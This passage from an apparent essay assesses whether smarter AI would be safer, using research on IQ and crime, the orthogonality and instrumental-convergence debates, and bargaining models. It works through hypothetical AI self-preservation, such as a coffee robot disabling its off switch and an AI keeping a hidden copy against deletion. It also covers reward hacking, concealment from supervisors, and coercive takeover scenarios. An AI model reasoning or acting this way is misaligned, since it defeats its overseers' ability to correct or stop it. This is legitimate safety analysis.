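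The groups also answered at different times, the high-IQ group in 1997 and the controls in 2004. Oleson estimated some of the IQ scores from people's education or occupation. Many of the people he approached probably never replied. Monk-Turner, Oleson and colleagues (2006), in *Gender Disparity in Criminal Offenses Among Persons of High IQ*, report on what seems to be the university part of the sample, in which 133 of 580 students returned the questionnaire. People with offences to report may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

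Some of the confessions may also be false. One man told Oleson that he was responsible for more than a dozen unsolved murders. Oleson and Chappell found that offenders with higher IQs reported more homicides than other offenders, but murder is so rare that one or two men like him could account for most of that correlation.

Oleson's results conflict with the Nordic ones less than they seem to, because he compared exceptionally clever people with clever people. His controls had a mean IQ of 115.4, which on the usual nine-band scale would put them in the top three bands, the ones with the fewest convictions in Finland. Crime may fall as IQ rises to about 115 and then level off, or even rise a little. The slight uptick in the Finnish data fits this, but the Swedish data don't, since violent convictions there kept falling all the way to the top band.

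The studies also count different things. The Finnish records stop at age 21, when few people have had much opportunity to commit tax fraud or insider trading, while Oleson asked about a whole lifetime and included white-collar crime. Many of the offences he asked about, such as copying copyrighted material, rarely lead to a conviction for anyone. Oleson regards his findings as preliminary. They give good reason not to assume that the downward trend continues among the very cleverest people, but they can't establish that it reverses.

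### Cooperation in the laboratory

Staying out of court is a low standard of good behaviour. A more direct test is whether clever people treat each other better when they could gain by cheating. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Journal of Political Economy, 2019).

The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same two people play repeatedly, even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating, because a partner can punish a defection in later rounds.

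The researchers tested participants' abstract reasoning, then divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them. Participants played repeated games for money within their own group, and after each round the game had a fixed chance of continuing. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As participants gained experience, cooperation rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

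Two other results make it unlikely that the cleverer players cooperated more because they were nicer. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, so that there was less future cooperation to lose, the difference between the groups disappeared. And in other games, where players did not have to give up an immediate gain for a later one, intelligence made much less difference. Kinder players should have cooperated more from the beginning, and in short games as well as long ones. The researchers also sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait closer to kindness, and found that it increased cooperation only temporarily.

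An example with invented payoffs shows what a clever player might be noticing. In each round, both players get 4 points if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the partner gets nothing. The partner cooperates until the first betrayal and then always defects. If each round has a three in four chance of being followed by another, a player who always cooperates expects 16 points in total, and one who always defects expects 7 + 6 = 13. If the chance is one in two, the cooperator expects 8 points and the defector 7 + 2 = 9. A selfish player who can work this out will cooperate in the longer game and defect in the shorter one.

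The experiments therefore support Hanson's idea, from premise 3, that capable agents will often find it worthwhile to deal fairly with others. But the players' partners could retaliate and were about as capable as they were. If an AI needed nothing from people and had no reason to fear their response, its situation would be closer to the short game. The better it understood that situation, the less reason it would have to cooperate, unless it cared about the people.

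### Why clever people offend less

Whether the human pattern is reassuring about AI depends on what causes it. Stewart-Williams suggests that clever people have more self-control, foresee consequences better and have more opportunities in life, so crime tempts them less. Upbringing and skill at avoiding the police probably also contribute.

Galloway and Pudney show that better opportunities alone could explain why abler people commit fewer crimes. In their model, a teenager decides whether to commit crimes for money. Crime takes time away from education, and a criminal record damages the teenager's prospects further. Abler teenagers usually gain more from education, so they have more to lose. The teenagers all want income, reason perfectly and have no conscience. Under most plausible assumptions, the abler ones still commit fewer crimes.

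In a presentation called *High-IQ Crime*, Oleson quotes a prisoner he interviewed who had been a successful management consultant with no criminal record until his firm made him redundant. At 43 and out of work, the man did "a feasibility study" and then started robbing banks. The police caught him at the third, which he said he had intended to be his last. His intelligence had not changed when he lost his job, but he had started using it to rob banks. If clever people behave well mainly because they have lawful opportunities, an AI would have the same reason to behave well only if people gave it something worthwhile to earn lawfully and to lose by breaking the rules.

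Self-control should carry over to AI in one sense, since a system that plans well will be able to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. This would prevent something like a bar fight, but it would make a harmful plan that takes years easier to carry out. A defender of the argument from geniuses could say that an AI has no temper to lose and never gets drunk. That seems right, and it removes a large cause of human violence. But the same is true of a stupid AI, so it isn't a reason to expect more capable AI to be safer.

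Upbringing is by definition distinct from a child's intelligence. Some of its effects may come through school. Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993), in *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, found that the link between low IQ and delinquency remained after they controlled for race, class and how hard boys seemed to try on the test. School performance accounted for the effect of IQ among Black boys, but not among white boys. The closest thing an AI has to an upbringing is its training, and a developer can make a system more capable without giving it the equivalent of good parents.

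Skill at avoiding detection would carry over most directly to a superhuman system, and it works against the argument. If abler people are harder to catch, crime is more likely to benefit them. Galloway and Pudney added this to their model and found that it weakens the tendency of abler people to offend less, and could conceivably reverse it. It also makes official records undercount crimes by abler people, though this bias is probably modest in humans. Galloway and Pudney cite a New Zealand study that matched young offenders by how much crime they admitted to, and found no significant difference in IQ between those the police had caught and those they hadn't. But nobody knows how large the bias would be for a system that understood its supervisors' methods better than they did.

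None of these explanations requires clever people to have better final goals. Some clever people may well be kinder, and Stewart-Williams mentions greater empathy as a possible reason why clever people are less violent. But the crime figures can't show this, because people with identical goals could produce the same figures if the cleverer ones had better jobs.

### How far the trend can be extended

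In an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, one participant complained that people who worry about AI had not engaged enough with research on IQ and crime. He accepted that there were good philosophical reasons to believe the thesis holds for AI. But he said that higher IQ is associated with less violence and antisocial behaviour in humans, which he considered evidence against the thesis.

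Another participant replied that the idea was not worth engaging with, and compared it to a mistake about rockets. Large rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones that startups build, and the very small ones used in war blow up very often. Nobody would conclude from this that a rocket a hundred times the size of the Saturn V must be safe, and then build one without further checks. He thought that anyone who tried to write down an argument for extending the IQ trend to superintelligence would notice similar flaws.

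The first participant had a good answer. Large rockets are safer because an explosion costs more, so their builders spend more on testing. Nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains, so the comparison doesn't explain why clever people are safer. He said that if intelligence and goals are independent in AI, somebody should explain why they appear linked in humans.

This demand is fair, but the research on crime largely meets it. Galloway and Pudney's model produces less crime among abler people without changing what anyone wants, so a link between IQ and crime need not be a link between IQ and goals. The orthogonality thesis also allows for some correlation, since it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A participant in another discussion added that humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds. A correlation among humans may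 mostly reflect which minds evolution happened to produce.

The rocket comparison is still right about extrapolation. A simple calculation shows that a real trend can reveal very little about what happens far beyond the data.

*Illustration 1 (invented numbers).* In some population, 20% of people with an IQ of 85 commit a crime, and 5% of people with an IQ of 115 do. A straight line through these two points falls by half a percentage point for each point of IQ:

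offending rate (%) = 20 − 0.5 × (IQ − 85)

At an IQ of 125 the line reaches zero, and at 145 it gives an offending rate of −10%, which is impossible, so the true relation must bend somewhere. The rate might fall by three quarters for every 30 points, which would give 1.25% at 145. It might stay at 5% from 115 upwards, or start to rise again, as Oleson's survey suggests. All of these fit the two measurements exactly, so we can't tell from the measurements which is correct.

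Frisell and colleagues used a probit curve, which avoids the impossible numbers because it approaches zero without reaching it. The curve fits Swedish conscripts quite well, but its shape outside the range of the data is an assumption, and nobody has checked it on anything more intelligent than those conscripts.

Even if the downward trend continued, it would apply only to the likelihood of harm, because the registers record whether a man has been convicted but little about how much damage he did.

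*Illustration 2 (invented numbers).* One agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of harming 10 people, so its expected harm is 0.1 people a year. A far more capable agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing harm, but it would harm 10,000 people. Its expected harm is 10 people a year, 100 times as much.

The second agent would have to be a thousand times less likely to do harm to be as safe as the first by this measure. The largest gap in the Nordic studies is seventeenfold, between the least and most able young men in Norway. Those men differed much less in how much harm they could do. A clever burglar can probably rob more houses than a stupid one, but the number either can rob is limited.

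## The objection that an AI could have different goals

The men in the Nordic registers differed a good deal in intelligence but much less in what they wanted. Nearly all of them wanted to have money and friends, to be respected, and to stay out of prison. Einstein and Haber wanted most of the same things. The main objection to the argument from geniuses is that an AI might not share these motives.

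What people do depends on what they want and how good they are at getting it. Evolution gave all humans roughly the same motives, which include sympathy and shame as well as greed. Comparing clever people with less clever ones therefore shows what extra ability does in an agent with human motives. An AI never evolved and need not have those motives, so the good conduct of human geniuses is poor evidence about how an equally able AI would behave.

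Driving works the same way. Better drivers have fewer accidents, partly because almost every driver wants to avoid them. If a driver wants to run someone over, skill puts the victim in more danger. Nobody could discover this from the accident statistics of ordinary commuters, however many commuters they covered.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which humans form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had the same architecture and the same types of neuron, and you might not be able to tell them apart by examining them. An AI could be less like us than an intelligent alien probably would be. The alien would have evolved too, so it would probably care about food, injury and its young, but an AI might care only about counting the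 grains of sand on an island.

LeCun agrees that AI would lack our evolved motives, and he finds this reassuring because it would have no desire for status. But evolution also gave people the motives that restrain them. A machine that lacks ambition because it never evolved would also lack guilt, fondness for children and fear of disgrace, unless somebody built them in.

If human conduct is a poor guide to AI, however, then Kaczynski and Stalin are no better evidence that AI will be dangerous than Einstein is that it will be safe. To show that there is reason to fear AI, critics need a positive argument about what an agent with unfamiliar goals would do.

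### The premise that divides Pinker from Bostrom

Pinker's premise is a slightly weaker version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker denies that intelligence brings any goals with it, while Bostrom also denies that intelligence rules any out. Someone who thinks a very clever mind would drop stupid goals could accept Pinker's claim but reject Bostrom's.

Pinker concludes that no machine will try to rule us unless somebody gives it that goal. Bostrom concludes that nobody should assume a superintelligence will have the benevolence or humility that people associate with wisdom. Their main disagreement is over whether an agent needs a *final* goal of gaining control in order to seek it. Pinker assumes that it does, but Bostrom thinks instrumental convergence would often give the agent enough reason. Without that further claim, the orthogonality thesis gives no more reason for alarm than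 Pinker's essay does.

Bostrom's main argument for the orthogonality thesis is that finding good plans is separate from deciding what counts as good, so a search for the best means can serve any end. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a self-driving car in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article that answers both Pinker and LeCun. Making the car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

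Bostrom also draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and not be moved to act on any of them. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. An intelligent system with a strong desire to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system can't have very complicated goals, because they would take up too much memory.

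### Possible, likely, or a product of training

These arguments show that a superintelligence with bad or bizarre goals is possible, but not that one is likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of a goal and a level of intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build.

Bostrom goes further in places, writing that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This was a natural view in 2012 if you pictured a programmer writing out the AI's goal by hand. But developers now begin by training their models on vast amounts of human writing, so it isn't obvious that a capable language model whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would be easier to make than one with roughly human habits of thought.

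A still more specific claim is that present training methods produce capable systems with bad goals. Russell points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results, works with any reward signal a programmer supplies. This is evidence that the method can produce many different goals, but it doesn't show which goals result when a company is trying to make something helpful. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments on trained models.

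Most people on both sides accept that such minds are possible. The argument from geniuses is seriously weakened only if such minds are also reasonably likely, so a defender can accept everything Bostrom proves about possibility and still ask why anyone should expect them.

### Whether better reasoning brings better morals

Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, but he rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in its place. If intelligence and good goals were orthogonal, or at right angles, more intelligence would not bring better goals. Aaronson thinks the angle is large but less than 90 degrees, so that more intelligence usually brings somewhat better goals. He compares the paperclip-maker to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but now cares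 mostly about heroin. When intelligence and good goals are separated to that degree, he writes, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart."

His main evidence is education, which he thinks has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He concedes that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan develop the bomb and sold the technology abroad, had never learned how to make nuclear weapons. But he argues that anyone who believes knowledge makes people morally better on the whole can't also believe that it leaves their goals unchanged.

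Knowledge may improve people's behavior by working through goals they already have. A child who learns that the owner of a stolen bicycle cried about it may stop stealing, because the child already dislikes making people cry. A con man who knows how his victims feel uses that knowledge to cheat them. Since nearly everyone has some concern for others, more education could improve a human society without changing anyone's final goals. Aaronson's evidence also comes from human history, so it faces the same objection as the evidence from geniuses.

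Moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, have a more ambitious argument. It starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. This seems irrational, and it is hard to imagine him keeping the preference if he were far more rational.

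One blogger who defends moral realism extends the point to AI, arguing that a mind vastly more capable than von Neumann's would notice that suffering is bad and that paperclips are not worth making for their own sake, just as it would notice mathematical truths. We can imagine a superintelligence that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies, but such a mind is implausible. The blogger thinks a superintelligence that fails to recognize what is valuable is about as implausible. Even so, the blogger gives the orthogonality thesis close to a 50% chance of being true.

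Bostrom discusses the same character and replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent. He could, for example, plan his week flawlessly so that all his dental work fell on a Tuesday. If full rationality includes sensitivity to moral facts, an AI might lack that and still be extremely good at getting results, and that ability is what matters for predicting what it could do to us. The realist's best response is that reasoning is general, so a mind that could outthink us about everything else would also outthink us about ethics.

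That response shows at most that the AI would know what is right. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had given it, yet not understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand the trouble perfectly well, but the trouble would not count against its plan because nobody had made avoiding it part of the goal.

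In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung summarises his 2024 reply in *Analysis* to the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They had argued that even humans can know which goals are morally right and reconsider their own, so a superintelligence surely could. Dung is willing to suppose that it could, but asks what reason it would have to change its goals. If its only final goal is G, and G has nothing to do with morality, then giving up G usually makes G less likely to be achieved. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to become someone who might join the opposing side, even if he thinks the opponents deserve to win.

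*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, disputes this step. It argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting any goal it still has. Once the footballer has changed sides, his old team's defeat is not his failure. That seems right after the change, but if somebody offers him a pill beforehand that would make him change sides, he can still see that swallowing it would leave his team a player short. Dung's argument requires only that he can see this. If the timing argument succeeds, it removes a reason for an agent to keep bad goals, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt good ones.

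Dung's case is mostly defensive. He gives some tentative reasons to think that orthogonality would hold for a superintelligence built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, but he leaves open how hard it would be to deliberately give such a system decent goals.

Even a superintelligence that found and followed the moral truth might not be safe for us. The blogger accepts that if it were objectively good for the machine to kill everyone, we should be killed. This position is consistent, but it is less reassuring than what LeCun and Pinker offered.

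### How an AI could seek control without a wish to dominate

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems were likely to have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom agrees with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", since it suggests an urge that the agent feels. People have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would cause trouble for almost everything else they want.

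This objection is a direct reply to LeCun, who may well be right that AI will have no instinct for dominance. An AI would still have a reason to seek control over money, computers or people if that control would help it finish its task.

Bostrom lists several things that would be useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. Better reasoning, better technology, and resources such as energy and raw materials also help. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. People have less reason to behave like this, partly because checking takes time that they want for other things.

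Russell's best-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. Whether it acts on that reason depends on the probabilities and payoffs involved.

*Illustration 3 (invented numbers).* The robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If nobody interferes, it succeeds 95% of the time. There is a 10% chance somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch before leaving, but the café might close in the meantime, so its chance of success would then be 93%.

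Go straight to the café: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

Disable the switch first: 0.93

The robot disables the switch. The calculation includes nothing about survival, rank or hostility to its owner, and a cleverer robot would be more likely to notice the option. But if the chance of being switched off were only 1%, going straight to the café would give 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, and the robot would leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch is the better choice only if that chance is above about 2%.

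Designers could also subtract points for tampering. With a penalty of 0.1, disabling the switch is worth 0.83, and at a 10% risk the robot leaves the switch alone. At a 30% risk, going straight to the café is worth only 0.67, so the robot disables the switch despite the penalty. The penalty also doesn't stop the robot from locking the door behind it so that nobody can reach the switch. Russell concludes that giving a machine a fixed objective is "simply bad engineering".

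He also claims that *any* objective people build into an AI will give it subgoals such as self-preservation. The robot that leaves its switch alone when the risk is 1% is a small counterexample, at least if having a subgoal means acting on it.

### How much instrumental convergence can predict

Two philosophers have developed this doubt at length. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he doesn't plan to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. Some reply that such costs will be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the costs are low without knowing the agent's desires.

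He then tests instrumental convergence on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, or give her more choices later. The third bias shows up in a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes, Sia knows what they are, and nothing else distinguishes them, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits the other nine times.

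None of this amounts to a general bias towards survival or power. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. A bias towards having more choices would make her more likely to pull the trigger. An action can also remain very improbable despite a bias towards it. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but will almost certainly pick neither.

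Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing power to be useful is only the first step in predicting catastrophe. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people who want money rob banks, and fewer still want to rule the world. Someone who predicts catastrophe must also show that AI systems will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and will care so little about other things that they consider the harm worthwhile.

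Aaronson has a related doubt about AI that pursues a single goal with complete devotion. He asks whether ChatGPT's goal is to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next word, both, or neither. Philosophers also dispute what it means for power to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of promotion, and that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

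Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they showed that if you shuffle an agent's possible rewards among the possible outcomes, most shufflings favour actions that keep more options open. Being switched off leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on can lead to many. If staying on can lead to three outcomes, and the agent cares only about where it ends up, being off has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shufflings.

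He replies by imagining a different off state. Instead of shutting down, the agent enters "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless internal states in which it can count sheep in different ways but which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the outside world, so by the same counting argument most agents should want to go there. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead treat the different ways of counting sheep as roughly equivalent, then counting outcomes is a bad way to predict what agents will do.

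Christian Tarsney gives the most careful reply to both critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the different probabilities it can give them. He proves that, on some versions of this definition, when one of two positions is clearly more powerful, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Often, however, neither position is clearly more powerful.

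For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions that give it different kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes does better in the second position, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. An agent that objects to only one outcome does better in the first, where it can be certain of avoiding it. So nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

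Near-absolute power is different because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty does well whether few or many outcomes would satisfy it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for total control. It predicts more about a superintelligence with a good chance of getting such control, unless the agent is already content with its prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

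This answers Gallow better than it answers Thorstad. Thorstad's bank customer doesn't rob the bank even when he is sure to get away with it, because he cares about more than money. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's values, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That is fair, but it makes the result depend on our knowing nothing about the agent's values. Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, if everyone at a table is happy to defer to everyone else about pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the choice.

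Another problem with Gallow's random desires is that they are unlike the goals companies train agents to pursue. Sia is as likely to want the coffee never to arrive as to want it to arrive, and an agent that doesn't want coffee has no reason to protect itself from an off switch on the way to the café. Companies train agents to produce results that would not otherwise happen, and for most such results it helps the agent to keep running and to have more resources. The agents people build may therefore have more reason than Sia to seek these things.

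### Goals that people choose and train

The best answer available to defenders of the argument from geniuses also rejects the assumption that an AI's goals are drawn at random. People decide what to train an AI for, and they will try to train it to be useful and decent. A commenter on Aaronson's essay wrote that engineers will program an AI's basic drives, and that if they make it value paperclips above everything else, it will be their own fault. Aaronson called this "very well-said". Gallow considers a similar point fair but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney says he hasn't given any reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

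Thorstad illustrates the answer with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If murder and blackmail are added as options, there are many more ways to rearrange the values, and most of them favour a crime. But it would be absurd to call Thorstad lucky that he isn't a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made him the way he is. Likewise, he argues, a superintelligence would need much less than perfect training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

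This is a good answer to the counting arguments. But it works only if developers produce the goals they intend, and there are well-known ways to fail. In one simple simulation, an agent earned reward for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

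Thorstad accepts these examples but thinks they depend on very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example Russell had used of a goal going wrong. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that a system with this much moral understanding is unlikely to make the sort of mistake a key-collecting program makes.

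The conversation is reasonable evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do to achieve a goal, since developers train chat models to give acceptable answers. The superintelligence in Dung's argument also understands morality and would probably give the same reply. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell us.

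Good goals would also have to hold up in situations unlike those in training. The most important is the one Tarsney describes, where the agent could get almost complete control. Developers can't safely test that situation in full. They can watch how a system behaves with a small budget and a supervisor, but they have to infer how it would behave if no supervisor could stop it. The coffee robot with a small penalty for tampering would pass most tests in which it was unlikely to be switched off.

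Finally, the people who choose the goals have to choose well. Haber used his skill for whatever the German army wanted, and an AI that does exactly what its developer intends is only as safe as the developer's intentions. If several companies and governments can build a superintelligence, a single careless or malicious group may cause a disaster unless others can contain it.

Evidence about humans might become relevant again if training gave an AI human motives along with human knowledge. Bostrom allows that a computer copy of a particular person's brain might keep that person's motives even after being made more intelligent. A language model is a much looser copy. It learns from the writing of both good and bad people, and its developers then train it further to do what customers will pay for. Researchers have to study the models to find out how much of an ordinary conscience survives this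 process. Premise 2 therefore gives little support to a defender who relies on good training, because Einstein's good character is no evidence that a company has trained its AI well.

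## When a capable agent would trade rather than steal

Even if the critics are right and a very capable AI ends up with goals that nobody intended, premise 3 holds that people could still live beside it fairly safely as long as it had lawful ways to get what it wanted. An AI that cared only about paperclips, for example, could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Hanson proposed this idea, and economists can say a good deal about when it holds because they have long studied why selfish people obey the law.

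### Crime as a choice

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of anything else the person could do with the same time and resources. On this account, criminals may have ordinary motives but more to gain from crime or less to lose. People would therefore commit fewer offences if conviction became more likely, punishment became heavier, or honest work paid better.

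Becker's theory applies to machines more easily than biographies of law-abiding geniuses do, because it requires only an agent that compares its prospects. But Becker also allowed for a person's willingness to break the law, which education might reduce. If an AI has no reluctance to break the law, only its calculation of gains, losses and probabilities can restrain it.

Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc, for a payoff of E, or steal it, for a payoff of S if the theft goes unpunished and −P if it is punished, with S > E > −P. In the simplest version of the model, a government is strong enough to punish the AI, and the AI trades if it expects the government to do so. People will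 punish a theft only if that leaves them better off than tolerating it, so they may let small thefts go.

Thompson's government never fails to catch the thief, whereas Becker's criminals often escape. Adding a probability of punishment, p, to Thompson's payoffs gives a simple rule. Theft has an expected payoff of (1 − p)S − pP, and the agent does at least as well by trading when this is no greater than E, which means when

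p ≥ (S − E) / (S + P)

*Illustration 4 (invented numbers).* If E = 10, S = 30 and P = 50, the threshold is 20/80 = 0.25, so a one in four chance of punishment is enough to deter the agent from stealing. If the agent can later steal much more (S = 100), the threshold rises to 90/150 = 0.6. A police force that punishes 40% of thefts would deter the first agent but not the second.

Greater ability probably also helps an agent avoid detection, so p may fall as the threshold rises. But it also increases what the agent can earn honestly, so whether the agent would rather trade or steal depends on whether the gains from trade or from theft grow faster.

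| What greater ability changes | E | S | P | Chance of punishment needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting point) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% |
| Gains from theft only | 10 | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| Both gains, honest work by less in absolute terms | 40 | 100 | 50 | 40% |
| Both gains, honest work nearly as lucrative as theft | 80 | 100 | 50 | 13% |
| Both gains tenfold, same punishment | 100 | 300 | 50 | 57% |
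| Both gains and the punishment tenfold | 100 | 300 | 500 | 25% |

If ability multiplies honest and dishonest gains equally but the punishment stays the same, the chance of being caught must still be higher to deter theft, because a fixed punishment matters less when the gains are larger. The punishment grows with ability if it is the loss of future earnings, as it is for the teenagers in Galloway and Pudney's model.

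Lawmakers can sometimes make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, since a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100. With an AI, they may soon run out of harsher penalties, because deletion is about the worst they can threaten, and an agent with a hidden copy of itself might not lose much if it were deleted.

Markets can also restrain an agent that steals from its own employer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit, but it also values a score, such as a pass on a test, that it can earn without doing the work. If many agents chase scores, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws the agents back to it.

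A second effect works against this. In the model, diverted computing raises the chance of a shared loss, which reduces profits but does not affect the scores. If the loss would destroy half of all output, raising its probability from 10% to 50% cuts the share of profits that firms expect to keep from 95% to 75%. Honest work becomes less attractive, so the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, and the agents in his model show restraint only because they care about profit.

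### Why rational parties usually avoid a fight

An AI that wanted to take over would have to consider resistance as well as punishment. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight costly wars when they could agree on the likely result beforehand. In his example, two parties have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

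More generally, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides shares cA and cB of the prize, both do better with a peaceful deal that gives A a share between

p − cA and p + cB.

The result assumes that the parties don't like gambling for its own sake and can divide whatever they are arguing about. It does not assume that they share any values, which makes it useful for thinking about AI.

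Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, has applied this argument to AI in several online debates. He argues that an AI with strange goals could sell its labour and buy what it wanted, and that a more skilled AI would simply earn higher wages. A takeover might fail, and each additional ally would raise the chance that somebody exposed the plan. He points out that countries with tiny armies mostly live unharmed beside much stronger neighbours. He makes an exception for an AI that values stealing in itself, but thinks such AIs are a small minority of possible agents.

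One critic replied with the example of an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people who were managing their side of a contract badly. If the AI released the disease, it would have a 40% chance of getting caught. Fearon's reasoning suggests that the AI and the people should negotiate, but the AI would then be demanding money in return for not releasing a disease. It may be able to profit from a secret attack without being able to threaten one openly. If people did pay, another AI could make the same threat soon afterwards.

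Barnett answers that in the near term a pandemic would cause a recession and provoke retaliation. He adds that later, when people controlled less of the world, AIs would have less reason to remove them, just as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. This comparison is less comforting than he intends, because hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land, often to people who had nothing against them.

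Even when both sides would rationally choose a bargain over war, the bargain may be terrible for people. The most they can hope to keep is 1 − p + cA, their own chance of winning plus the AI's losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. If the AI would win with 95% probability and lose the equivalent of 2% of the prize by fighting, people could keep at most 7% and would have to give up the rest to avoid war.

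Fearon also explains that rational parties may still fight because they know things they can't safely reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining its plan of attack, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a way into the power grid would face the same difficulty, because proving that it could get in would let engineers fix the vulnerability.

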